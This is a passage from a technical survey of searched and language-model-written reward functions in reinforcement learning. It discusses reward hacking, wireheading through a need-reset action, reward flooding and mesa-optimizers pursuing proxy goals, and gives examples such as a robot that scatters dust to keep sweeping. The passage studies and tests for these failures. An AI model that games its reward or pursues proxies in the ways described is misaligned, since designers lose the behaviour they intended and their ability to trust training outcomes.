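where $d$, $l$ and $r$ are the distances of the gripper and its two fingers from the handle, and $x$ is how far the drawer is open. The first two terms never exceed 1, while the last reaches about 2,440 at the opening that counts as success. The idea is clear: reaching for the handle matters at first, and once the drawer starts to move, hardly anything else does. Such large values also dominate the correlation, so it probably says little about the earlier part of the task.

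The other example, for a hand turning an object (correlation −0.26), looks more like two mistakes. Its code compares quaternions, sets of four numbers that describe an orientation. Reversing all four signs gives the same orientation, but it can change the rotation term, which is either 1 or 1.65 when the object is correctly oriented. The term can also be 1 when the object is half a turn away. Another term is meant to keep the fingertips near the object, but it gives the maximum score to any fingertip more than 10 centimetres away. A separate penalty of 0.5 only partly offsets this. With the rotation term at 1, the reward is 0.5 when all five fingertips are out of range and 0.41 when all five are at 9 centimetres.

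This reward's improvement over the sparse reward was still 1.45 times that of the human-written one. Field, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Text2Touch* that Eureka adds a fixed success bonus to the generated reward. This bonus, which is not in the printed code, may partly explain the result, since it could have taught the hand the task despite the flawed terms.

Starting Eureka from the human reward helped on every task tried. The team included tasks on which the human reward had done well relative to Eureka's and tasks on which it had done badly, so the gain did not depend on a good starting point. In both printed examples, throwing an object and pouring from a kettle, the first revision kept all the human reward's input variables and changed only how it combined them. This fits the team's view that people do less well at combining variables.

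In *PCGRLLM* (2025), which trains agents to generate game levels, the language model's rewards did better than human-written ones in two scenarios dominated by spatial constraints, but worse in two that combined several conditional goals. The paper recommends that the model write a first version of the reward and that people then tune it.

### The same terms with different weights

In the Gran Turismo work, Ma and colleagues tried to separate the effect of a reward's terms from that of its weights. They computed 200 generated rewards on laps driven at different stages of training, and correlated each with the expert-written reward used to train GT Sophy. They then adjusted each generated reward's weights to maximize the correlation. The correlations rose, but the generated rewards still differed clearly from the human one.

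With one of the best generated rewards as the reference instead, adjusting the weights brought the average correlation to almost 1. The language model had therefore repeatedly written nearly the same reward with different weights. All 200 rewards had terms for progress, collisions and leaving the track, and 91% had one for smooth driving. Sophy's reward has similar terms, but its designers included a more complex collision penalty based on an estimate of which driver was at fault.

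Similarity to Sophy's reward only weakly predicted how well an agent would race. Its correlation with finishing position was −0.177, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Ma and colleagues also took the final rewards from two unsuccessful searches, adjusted their weights so that they correlated almost perfectly with the good generated reward, and retrained the agents. One agent improved, but the other finished higher while colliding more, so even a nearly perfect correlation did not guarantee the same driving.

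### Is the code easier to read?

The Eureka team prints a human reward and a searched one for the same task, in which two hands each push a block to its own goal. The human code is long, with many disabled lines from earlier attempts and an action penalty that it computes but never uses. Simplified, it comes to

$$R_{\text{human}} = 7.4 - 5(d_L + d_R) - (f_L + f_R),$$

where $d_L$ and $d_R$ are the two blocks' distances from their goals, and $f_L$ and $f_R$ add up the fingertips' distances from the blocks. Eureka's code is tidy and well labelled:

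$$R_{\text{Eureka}} = 0.25\left(e^{-0.5a_L} + e^{-0.5a_R} + e^{-0.1h_L} + e^{-0.1h_R}\right).$$

Here $a_L$ and $a_R$ are the distances from the block to the left and right goals, and $h_L$ and $h_R$ are the hands' distances from the block. The task has two blocks, but all four terms use the position of a single block, so no term tracks the other one. The constants are also strangely weak, since moving a hand from half a metre away right up to the block adds only 0.01 to the reward. The human-written reward tracks both blocks, though it is hard to read. The searched reward's omission is easy to find because its code is easy to read.

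Field and colleagues measured the difference on a harder task, in which a robot hand with touch sensors had to rotate objects without dropping them. Five language models wrote rewards for this task using a modified version of Eureka. The table shows the three rewards that the team also tested on a real hand. Halstead volume measures a program's size from its total number of operators and operands and the number of distinct ones.

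| Reward | Variables used | Lines of code | Halstead volume | Rotations, simulated | Rotations, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66 | 111 | 2,576 | 4.92 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7 | 24 | 370 | 5.48 | 1.28 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 35 | 317 | 5.46 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 12 | 43 | 994 | 5.26 | 1.37 |

The generated rewards had correlations of 0.30 to 0.47 with the human-written one. Most combined a few terms for contact, position and success, whereas the human-written reward had several overlapping terms for orientation and smoothness. The generated rewards are shorter, and Field and colleagues conclude that they are easier to interpret, but length doesn't show whether each term does what its label suggests.

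Prompts also account for some of the style. Eureka's prompt includes a tip to use exponentials with adjustable constants, and the Gran Turismo prompt includes a request for as few components as possible. These models may also write tidy code by default. *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) found models' general-purpose code about as readable as human code. On its real-world software tasks, the models' code scored higher in 51% to 65% of comparisons. An hour of tidying might also make the human rewards in these studies much more readable.

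Rewards from numerical searches can be harder to interpret even when they are short, as Google's navigation formula and its humanoid's survival weights showed.

### A better principle or a closer fit

A searched reward may beat a human-written one because it expresses the task better, or because the search fitted it to one learner and one simulator. Most of the experiments don't separate these two explanations. Eureka used the same PPO settings to choose its rewards and to test them. The benchmarks' designers had tuned those settings for the human rewards, but the search could still select rewards that suited them. The test in a different simulator, MuJoCo, used a new search, so it shows that the method transfers but not that a particular reward does. The Capture the Flag comparison is similarly ambiguous because the evolved reward table included events that earned no Quake points.

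Results on the real robot hand are better evidence against the idea that the generated rewards merely fit the simulator, since all three kept their lead over the human-written reward there. But across six combinations of palm direction and rotation axis, GPT-4o's reward did worse than the human one in three, and the other two generated rewards did worse in two each. All the rewards also used the same learning algorithm.

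Evidence is mixed on whether a reward still works when moved to another learner. Zheng and colleagues' learned reward still helped when they switched from actor-critic to Q-learning, whereas Booth and colleagues found that the ranking of rewards changed almost completely between learners. Both can be true, because a reward can help many learners without being the best for any of them. A change in the environment can matter more. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), agents trained on a reward found by search stopped learning the task once they had a free action that reset their needs.

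A direct test would compare the human-written and searched formulas, each with its original numbers and again with numbers tuned using the same number of training runs. It would train new agents on all four rewards, without further changes, using several algorithms and at least one other simulator. If tuning the human-written formula closed the gap, the searched reward's advantage would lie in its numbers. If the searched formula led only with the original algorithm or simulator, it would be a closer fit to that setup. If it still led after both formulas were tuned, and across algorithms and simulators, that would be good evidence that it uses a better principle.

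## How searched rewards depart from what the designer wanted

Even a reward that passed such a test could train agents to do something the designer doesn't want, because the test would still compare rewards by fitness. The designer's intent reaches an agent in three steps, each of which can fail separately: the designer expresses the intent as a fitness measure, the search finds a reward that raises fitness, and training on that reward produces a policy.

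### Three gaps

The fitness measure can differ from what the designer wanted even before the search starts. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, give the example of using average speed to measure traffic flow, which could lead vehicles to block highway on-ramps. Suppose ten cars drive at 30 metres per second and five slower ones join them at 15, for an average of 25. If something blocks the ramp, the five cars are stuck there and the average on the highway rises to 30. A search with this fitness measure would favour rewards that cause the blockage. Eureka's humanoid is a milder case, since most viewers preferred one that ran slightly slower.

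The selected reward differs from the fitness when it gives credit for things that the fitness doesn't count. Designers often search for rewards in order to find these extras, because they help a limited learner. The extras cause trouble when an agent can collect them without doing the task. For example, agents that had a free action for resetting their needs stopped learning the task.

Finally, the policy may not maximize the reward it trained on. For example, the sparse reward on the 8×8 DoorKey grid matched the fitness, but agents trained on it rarely succeeded.

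### What more search does to each gap

The more candidate reward functions a search tries, the more likely it is to return one whose agent exploits a flaw in the fitness measure. Suppose one candidate in 100 trains such an agent, and that this agent outscores all the others. A search over 16 candidates then has a 15% chance of including such a candidate and returning it as the best result, and a search over 400 has a 98% chance.

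Testing more candidates usually narrows the gap between fitness and reward, but the outer loop lowers a candidate's score for a mismatch only if it changes what the trained agents do. Google's navigation formula seemed to reward loitering, but it survived because this didn't change the agents' behavior.

Longer training brings each agent's policy closer to the best one under the reward, which can turn a harmless mismatch into a harmful one. The navigation robots might have stopped reaching their goals if they had trained long enough to discover loitering. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions a simulated runner that learned to cartwheel under better optimization and scored so far above earlier agents that it broke the simulator. The paper also cites experiments in which the proxy and true rewards rose together at first, then the true reward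 collapsed while the proxy kept rising. Good behaviour after a short training run is therefore weak evidence that an agent will behave well after a longer one.

### A definition of reward hacking

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ under the proxy reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its average return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if the set of possible policies contains some $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

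$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from policy $\pi$ to policy $\pi'$ can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. One example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room, but the proxy counts only the attic.

| Rooms the robot cleans | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
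| Bedroom and kitchen | 0 | 2 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |

A robot that changes from the first policy to the second gains 1 under the proxy and loses 1 under the true reward. If the proxy counts both the attic and the bedroom, no such pair of policies exists, even though the proxy still ignores the kitchen. A proxy can safely ignore a detail that matters little enough. A proxy of 1 per room is unhackable when the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes hackable when the kitchen is worth 3, because the attic and bedroom together are worth more than the kitchen under the proxy (2 against 1) but less under the true reward (2.5 against 3).

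These safe cases disappear once the robot can act at random. In one example, the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, although every room is truly worth 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time has a proxy return of 0.9 and a true return of 1.9. A policy that always cleans only the attic has a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 1. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return by 0.1 but lowers the true return by 0.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies the same way or if one of them gives every policy the same return. Potential-based shaping meets this condition because it leaves the ranking unchanged, but nearly every other searched reward does not.

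The definition requires only that a harmful switch exist, whether or not training would make it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticizes this standard as too restrictive. It argues that a definition should cover only proxies that were reasonable to begin with, judged by their correlation with the true reward, and should set a threshold of true return below which hacking has occurred. In a reward search, one natural threshold is the fitness of an agent trained on the plain task reward. If agents trained on a searched reward fall below that threshold, the searched reward has done harm, regardless of its formula.

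### Rewards that agree only where the search looked

An outer loop compares a limited number of trained agents in a limited set of environments, so two rewards can score equally well there and still lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

Suppose the corridor robot's door is always at the right-hand end. One reward function gives 1 for going through the door, and another gives 1 for reaching the right-hand end. Both train the same policy, so they have the same fitness and the search picks between them by chance. In a new corridor with the door on the left, robots that train on the first reward learn to go left to the door, while robots that train on the second learn to go right to a blank wall.

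There can be many such rewards. If a reward assigns 0 or 1 to each of 20 kinds of event, and only 15 of these ever occur during the search, the values for the other 5 are never tested. Every reward therefore belongs to a group of $2^5 = 32$ that testing in the search environments cannot distinguish.

Even with the right reward, a trained policy can have the same ambiguity. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it may go to either, because going to doors and going to red things both earned full reward in training. Retraining the agent in the new maze would correct this, but retraining the corridor robots would not correct their reward for reaching the right-hand end.

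Their second example has a button that turns on a lamp ten seconds later. An agent rewarded for pressing the button and an agent rewarded for light both press as often as they can. The delay could in principle reveal which event earns the reward, but selection depends only on the pressing. As long as the lamp works, a search that scores agents by how long it is lit would likewise give both rewards the same score.

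### How reward code from language models fails

Many faults in rewards written by language models are much cruder than this. Wang and colleagues labelled the main fault in each of 49 rewards from runs in which a model had revised its own code.

- **Reward flooding, 23 rewards.** A bonus at every step outweighs the reward for finishing.
- **Misunderstanding the task or its code, 17 rewards.** In the grid world, for example, action 0 means "turn left", but a reward may treat it as a direction of travel.
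- **Other, rare or mixed faults, 9 rewards.** Only one of these was a bonus too small to have any effect.

These counts show which faults are common among rewards that needed repair, not how often a new reward fails. The researchers assigned the labels themselves, and another language model agreed with 35 of the 49. Misunderstandings were the main problem in grid worlds, while flooding was the main problem in robot control.

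One DoorKey reward shows how flooding happens. It gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door, and 0.01 for each step spent holding the key. With the team's discount factor of 0.99, holding the key indefinitely is worth up to $0.01 / (1 - 0.99) = 1$, more than twice the other two bonuses combined. Agents succeeded 29% of the time in a short trial. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that most known examples of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high in some situations, often because people misjudge how small amounts add up.

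How often a first attempt works depends heavily on the model and the prompt's contents. The table gives average success rates for rewards that a model wrote in one attempt, with ten training runs per row and task. KeyCorridor is a related grid task set along a corridor. The full prompt documents every action and data field and warns against repeated bonuses.

| Model and prompt | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
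|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, short prompt | 58.3% | 31.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, full prompt | 79.2% | 52.1% |
| Claude Opus 5, full prompt | 91.1% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, full prompt | 99.5% | 62.7% |

Results within a row varied widely, and with the short prompt most DoorKey rewards worked either almost perfectly or hardly at all. Many differences between neighbouring rows could therefore be due to chance, but the rise from 31% to 84% on KeyCorridor is too large to be. With the full prompt, none of the tested rewards used an invalid action or a data field that didn't exist. A bad reward can also worsen performance on an easy task. On the 5×5 grid, where the sparse reward alone was enough, rewards from the short prompt averaged 85.3%.

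All of these faults are mismatches between the reward and the fitness function, so an outer loop that trains an agent on each candidate reward and measures the agent's success can discard most of them. This doesn't protect against faults in the fitness function itself.

### Safety instructions on a real robot

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, ran into a fault of that kind when they extended Eureka to real robots. Their main task was to make a small four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, run at 2 metres per second. The fitness in simulation added up

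$$e^{-(v-2)^2/0.25}$$

over all steps, where $v$ is the forward speed. Nothing in this measure depends on how hard the motors work. A robot that runs carefully at 1.8 metres per second scores 15% less than one that thrashes its legs and runs at exactly 2. Simulated robots can often score higher by overexerting their motors, so the search tends to favour rewards without safety terms.

The team's remedy was to change the prompt. The plain version asked only for the target speed. The other added that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with the torso near a height of 0.34 metres, the body level, and the legs moving smoothly within their joint limits. The two searches produced these rewards:

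$$R_{\text{plain}} = e^{-(v-2)^2/2} - 0.25\,a - 0.25\,\omega$$

$$R_{\text{safe}} = e^{-|v-2|} \cdot e^{-5|h-0.34|} \cdot e^{-5k} \cdot e^{-0.1a} \cdot L$$

Here $a$ is the change between successive actions, $\omega$ is how fast the body rotates, $h$ is the torso's height and $k$ measures its tilt. $L$ is 1 if every joint is within its limits and 0 otherwise. The plain reward penalizes jerky actions and rotation but ignores height and joint limits. The safe reward also multiplies its terms, so good speed cannot make up for bad posture. A torso 10 centimetres too low reduces the reward by 39%, and a joint beyond its limit reduces it to zero.

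The team then ran the policies on a five-metre track. They had also trained some of the policies with domain randomization, which varies the simulator's friction, masses and other physical settings so that a policy can work on a real robot.

| Reward | Domain randomization | Average real speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | none | 0.00 |
| Safety instructions | none | 1.21 |
| Safety instructions | chosen by GPT-4 | 1.66 |
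| Human-written | chosen by people | 1.32 |

The first two rows are the fair comparison for the safety instructions, because neither policy had domain randomization. The robot trained with the plain search's reward could not walk at all, while the robot whose reward came from the search with safety instructions covered most of the track. The difference is large, but it comes from only two rewards, and another plain search might have produced one that worked.

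The instructions also contained much of the solution. A person supplied the torso height, level posture and joint limits, and GPT-4 turned them into reward terms and chose their weights. For the harder task of walking on a yoga ball, the prompt suggested a scale for any penalty on motor torque.

Ma and colleagues' prompt changed which rewards GPT-4 proposed, but the outer loop still selected for speed alone, so a much longer search could weaken the prompt's protection. Adding torque and joint limits to the fitness function would stop the loop from selecting for speed alone, though the designer would then have to decide how to weigh each limit against speed.

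### The argument from evolution

These failures involve rewards that people can read and policies that people can test. Hubinger and colleagues argue more generally that selection tends to produce agents with goals other than the one it selects for. They focus on neural networks that have learned to search for plans, which they call mesa-optimizers, and whose goals nobody wrote down. They illustrate the argument with human evolution, where the goals are evolved likes and dislikes, so it extends naturally to evolved rewards. The argument has five premises.

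1. **Selection acts on behaviour.** The outer loop scores what an agent does and never compares the agent's reward with the fitness directly.
2. **Many rewards produce equally good behaviour during the search.** Only a few of these agree with the fitness everywhere.
3. **Proxies can work better than the fitness itself.** An agent that simply dislikes pain needn't work out why injury is bad for it. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to realize that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.
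4. **The trained agent pursues its reward.** It looks for actions that score well by that reward, including actions it never took in training.
5. **Circumstances change.** The agent meets situations in which the proxy and the fitness no longer go together.

If all five hold, the agent will competently pursue the proxy at the expense of fitness. In one of the paper's examples, a robot learns to value sweeping dusty floors, so when it can, it scatters the dust again to keep sweeping. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but people value food, company and sex, and many decide not to have children.

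The first two premises hold for almost any reward search. Singh and colleagues' experiments support the third, since their simulated animals did better with proxies such as a penalty for thirst. But the proxies helped because the animals were limited, so a search should favor proxies less as learners improve. Even then, the second premise implies that many proxies would do no worse. The fourth premise is the least certain, and one of the main objections concerns it.

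### Can continued selection correct the reward?

If pursuing a proxy no longer improves fitness, agents that pursue it will score badly, and a search that is still running will replace their rewards. Something like this happened in DeepMind's population of soccer agents, where the reward weight on running at the ball fell once the agents had learned to move.

This correction starts only after agents have failed, and it stops when the search ends and the designer deploys a fixed policy. It also moves the reward toward the fitness, which doesn't help if the fitness is wrong. If agents evolve together, the best reward keeps changing with the population, so the search may never catch up with it.

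Abrantes and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing proxies with a fixed reward based directly on the survival and reproduction of an agent's genes, including copies carried by relatives. In two simple simulated worlds, agents that learned from this reward survived and reproduced better than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. Biological evolution could not use such a reward, because an animal cannot observe its genetic success. A designer often can supply fitness as a reward, and proxies are then useful only if they speed up learning.

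### Do trained policies aim at reward at all?

In the 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against the idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward. In a policy-gradient method, the reward determines how strongly each update reinforces the actions that came before it. The policy need not represent the reward, and it can keep acting the same way after the reward signal is gone. The one-parameter corridor robot is an extreme example because its only parameter does not represent a reward.

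This counts against the fourth premise as it applies to evolved rewards. Knowing what reward an agent trained on isn't enough to tell what it will pursue, or whether it pursues anything. Hubinger and colleagues accept part of this. They call a system an optimizer only if it searches internally for options that score well by some objective. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle without searching for anything, and many trained networks may not search this way either.

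The objection doesn't make searched rewards safe. A policy made of habits can still fail when circumstances change, as with the agent that goes to red objects, but it is less likely to find clever new ways to raise its reward. The objection also applies less to agents that use the reward when they act. Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird compares possible plans by the reward they would bring, so it aims at its reward, and changing the reward changes its behaviour at once. Agents that keep learning after the search ends fall between these two cases, because the reward continues to shape their habits.

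### Is biological evolution a good guide?

Biological evolution differs from AI training in ways that may matter. Evolution can shape a brain only through DNA, which holds far too little information to specify every connection, while gradient descent adjusts each weight of a network directly. Early humans could not observe DNA or infer that it existed, so they could have cared about it only if they were born with a model of genetics. A machine's designers can make the fitness observable, inspect the reward and change either one. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't expect the comparison to hold up under close scrutiny, and they use it as an illustration and, to some extent, as proof that such a mismatch can occur. We can't estimate from one such case how likely the mismatch is in machines.

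The core of the argument does not depend on biology, though, since the mazes with red doors satisfy its first two premises. Reward search is also closer to evolution than ordinary training is, because the outer loop often passes on only a short formula or program, and each new agent has to learn its behaviour from scratch. The 14 numbers of DeepMind's evolved social reward carry less information than DNA does. The comparison fits population-based training less well, because agents there inherit trained networks along with rewards, as if children inherited their parents' memories.

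## Testing and repairing a searched reward

A designer can test for many of these failures before relying on a searched reward. It makes sense to start with the simplest tests, because a reward that fails them may not be worth studying further.

| Test | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|
| Retrain on fresh random seeds | The reward's score was partly luck. |
| Run a random search with the same budget | Good rewards are easy to find without the search method. |
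| Try a held-out task | The reward fits only the tasks used in the search. |
| Change the learner | The reward makes up for one learner's weaknesses. |
| Add an exploit that the search never contained | The reward can be collected without doing the task. |
| Watch the trained agents | The fitness leaves out something the designer cares about. |

### A reward made of four drives

*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, a November 2026 study by Chase Metoyer, covers most of this list for a single reward. The agents act in MiniGrid, the family of small grid worlds that includes DoorKey, and their reward imitates drives such as hunger. An agent has four needs, each tied to one event: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and changing the state of a door (or opening a box). Each need $h_k$ lies between 0 and 1 and starts every episode at 0.5. It grows by a refill rate at each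 step and falls by a fixed relief when its event happens. The total drive and the reward are

$$V(h) = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k h_k^2, \qquad r_t = V(h_t) - V(h_{t+1}),$$

so the agent earns reward when its drive falls. The search sets a weight, a relief and a refill rate for each need, twelve numbers in all. Agents train on this reward plus the task reward.

In the reward that Metoyer eventually selected, the pickup need has a weight of 0.632. One pickup empties this need and it never refills, so the first pickup of an episode gives a reward of $0.632 \times 0.5^2 = 0.158$ and later ones give nothing. The drop and door needs work the same way, and only the need for new views refills. The rewards add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an agent can never collect more than 0.64 in an episode.

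Metoyer ran two searches of 120 candidates each, one with CMA-ES and one that drew the twelve numbers at random. Each candidate was used to train six agents, for a total of 1,440 runs. Three agents trained on the 8×8 DoorKey grid and three on UnlockPickup, where the agent has to unlock a door and pick up a box. Fitness was the success rate averaged over all of training. Metoyer then trained 20 more agents with each of the top three candidates from each search, which brought the total to 1,560 runs.

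Before the search began, Metoyer pre-registered the study by publishing a protocol that fixed the code, the list of random candidates, the rule for picking a winner and all the main statistical tests. Pre-registration prevents a researcher from reporting only the comparisons that turned out well.

### Fresh seeds and the luck of the winner

When a search picks the highest-scoring candidate, as Eureka does from batches of 16, luck inflates the top score, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose 100 candidate rewards all have a true success rate of 60%, and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. The best of the 100 will score about 72.5% on average, which is 2.5 standard errors too high. Retraining with that reward on fresh seeds will give an average score of 60%.

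When candidates really do differ, only part of the winner's lead is luck. If true quality and noise both follow bell curves, with standard deviations $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_n$, the share of the lead that disappears on retesting is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_n^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_n^2}.$$

With equal standard deviations, half of the lead disappears.

Metoyer's six finalists changed as follows.

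| Search | Score in the search | Score on fresh seeds |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.707 | 0.587 |
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 |
| CMA-ES | 0.676 | 0.497 |
| Random | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Random | 0.584 | 0.626 |
| Random | 0.510 | 0.619 |

The drops in score are about as large as luck in selection would produce. Judging from how much later runs of the selected reward varied, a score from three runs per task has a standard error of about 0.06, so the best of 120 equally good candidates would score about 0.15 too high by chance. But luck in selection cannot explain why all three random-search finalists rose. The two groups used different seeds for the retest, which may have affected the scores, and Metoyer tested neither explanation.

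The protocol selected the finalist with the best retest score from each search, so the CMA-ES winner was the candidate that scored 0.596 on the retest, not the one with the highest search score. A retest score used for selection also slightly overestimates performance. In the final evaluation, with 20 new agents per task, the CMA-ES reward averaged 0.593 across the two tasks, and the random-search reward averaged 0.581, down from 0.632.

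Retraining is even more important when the reward and the policy developed together, as in population-based training. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward learned from human preferences alongside a policy can fail to train a new policy from scratch.

### Random search with the same budget

On the two training tasks, the pre-registered tests found no advantage for the CMA-ES reward over the random-search reward. Metoyer suggests that only four choices mattered: a positive weight on pickups, a positive weight on door changes, and no refill for either. A random draw gets all four right one time in 16, so 120 draws would include about seven or eight such rewards. The comparison covers only one winner from each method, so it doesn't show that random search is as good as CMA-ES in general.

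When a language model writes the reward, the equivalent check is to have it write several independently and keep the best. Wang and colleagues compared this with having the model revise one reward using training diagnostics. With the same number of training episodes, revision reached 86.7% success on KeyCorridor, and keeping the best of three rewards reached 60.1%. Each method was repeated only ten times, so the gap could be due to chance. On UnlockPickup, both methods reached 24.3%.

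The budget could also go into longer training on the plain reward. On the 8×8 DoorKey grid this barely helped, with 4.7% success against 97.6% for revised rewards. Longer training worked better than revising the reward on the one-legged Hopper robot, which scored 882 with the plain reward and extra training and 525 with the revised rewards.

### A task outside the search

Metoyer's held-out task was a larger version of KeyCorridor, where the agent must find a key behind one of several doors and then open a locked door. The table gives the average success rate over training, with 20 agents per reward and task. An agent counted as solving the task if its success rate was at least 90% at the end of training.

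| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (held out) | Agents that solved KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES search | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 |
| Random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 |
| Task reward alone | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Hand-wired drives | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 |

The CMA-ES reward clearly transferred, since the task reward alone taught the agents almost nothing. But on KeyCorridor, a reward that Metoyer hand-designed for an earlier study did much better. It counted only key pickups and the opening of the locked door, so it included task knowledge that the searched reward lacked. On UnlockPickup, where it counted any pickup and the opening of any door, it did far worse than the searched reward.

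The gap on KeyCorridor likely arises because the searched function gives a reward only for the first door change. In a corridor with several doors, the agent has probably received it before reaching the locked one. This weakness could not show up in the two training tasks because both involve the same short sequence of a key and a door. Metoyer recommends searching on tasks with different structures, such as several doors or distracting objects.

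A learned reward can pass one held-out test and still fail in another setting. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), a reward learned in one grid world gave very different values from the true reward in a second, yet agents trained on it did almost as well there as agents trained on the true reward. In another world, the same reward would have led the agent to an object that destroyed its goal, leaving it with a true return of zero.

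### A different learner

All of Metoyer's agents used PPO with one group of settings, so the study didn't test its rewards with other learners or settings. Such a test matters because Booth and colleagues found that rankings of rewards changed almost completely from one learner to another. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) ran a more thorough version on a small hungry-thirsty grid. They scored each reward by averaging over three algorithms, 18 combinations of learning and exploration rates, and ten seeds, or 540 training runs per reward.

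That many runs are practical only in a very small environment. In larger ones, testing the reward with even one other learning algorithm is informative. A reward that fails this test may still be useful with the original learner, but the designer would need to test it again after any upgrade to that learner.

### An exploit the search never contained

MiniGrid has an action called "done" that normally does nothing. Metoyer changed it to reset all four needs to zero, then trained new agents on DoorKey with the CMA-ES reward. An agent that takes this action at the start of an episode gets the full 0.64 at once. In the protocol, Metoyer had predicted a collapse, and average success over training fell from 0.829 to 0.136. Only 4 of 20 agents solved the task, compared with all 20 when the action did nothing. Agents trained with the task reward alone had averaged 0.286, so adding the searched reward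 now made performance worse.

Late in training, the agents chose the reset on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice among seven actions. The reset raised their intrinsic reward only slightly, from 0.592 to 0.637 per episode. The damage probably came from losing guidance. After a reset, the needs for pickups, drops and doors are empty and never refill, so taking the key and opening the door no longer earn any reward.

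Metoyer's earlier study, *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), found a similar failure called wireheading, in which an agent triggers its reward signal directly. Agents with the hand-designed drives pressed a reset and stopped solving the task, even though solving it was the best policy under their reward. Calculating the best policy is therefore not enough to show that a reward is safe to train on.

The 2026 search result comes from one reward on one small task, where a reset was always available and carried no penalty. An exploit harder to find might do less damage.

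### Watching the agents

Some failures appear only when someone looks at what the agents do. In the Gran Turismo work, Ma and colleagues saw agents gain an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts, so they added time spent off the track to their evaluation.

Automatic warnings can help catch reward hacking, but they also produce false alarms. Wang and colleagues used a detector that reported possible reward hacking when an agent's average reward was above 0.5 and its success rate was below 20%. Removing the detector raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%, though with only three runs per condition. Simulated running tasks have no success measure, so their recorded success rate was always zero. The detector therefore gave a warning in every round, and the language model responded by deleting useful parts of the reward.

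### Checking a reward against human rankings

A person can also rank recorded behaviour, and the designer can check whether the reward ranks it the same way. This requires no new training. Muslimani and colleagues measure the agreement with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which the Gran Turismo filter used in a simpler form without ties:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)}},$$

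where $P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order and $Q$ the number they put in opposite orders. $X$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y$ counts pairs tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient runs from −1 to 1. Potential-based shaping doesn't change it if the compared recordings start from the same state and the task continues indefinitely.

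In one example, a self-driving car's reward totals 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on 10% of trips averages $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$, so the reward ranks it above a parked car, but most people would rank the parked car higher. These four options form six pairs, and the reward agrees with most people on the other five. Subtracting the one disagreement from the five agreements and dividing by the number of pairs gives an agreement score of $(5 - 1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

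The team tested whether the coefficient helps designers by asking 11 people with reinforcement-learning experience to choose between pairs of rewards for the hungry-thirsty task. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time without the coefficient and 93% of the time with it. The coefficient used a ranking of only 12 recordings, and on this task its values closely tracked those computed from 1,200. But the ranking came from the task's own metric rather than a human expert, and the comparison left out the time an expert would need to rank the recordings. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) extends the measure from tuning rewards to learning them.

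Like EvoNav's ranking test, the coefficient can miss an exploit that doesn't appear in any recording, such as the reset, and it can penalize a useful exploration bonus.

### Adding known exploits to the search

Once a designer knows about an exploit, the simplest repair is to add an environment that allows it and search again. Rewards that the exploit ruins will then score badly. In Metoyer's search, three runs per candidate on a version of DoorKey with the reset would have added 720 runs to the original 1,440.

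The twelve-number reward can in fact discourage a reset. Suppose pickups and door changes each have a weight of 0.5 and enough relief to empty their needs at once. The other two needs have weights of −0.6, and no need refills. If new views and drops bring no relief, the first pickup and the first door change each pay 0.125, but a reset at the start pays

$$0.5^2 \times (0.5 + 0.5 - 0.6 - 0.6) = -0.05.$$

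Nothing in the original search favored this kind of reward, because its environments had no reset. It is still unknown how well agents would learn from such a reward.

This repair works only for exploits that someone has thought of. The reset also stops being a useful test, because a reward selected for resisting it will probably resist it again, whatever its other weaknesses. The designer therefore needs to keep at least one different exploit out of the search and use it for testing.

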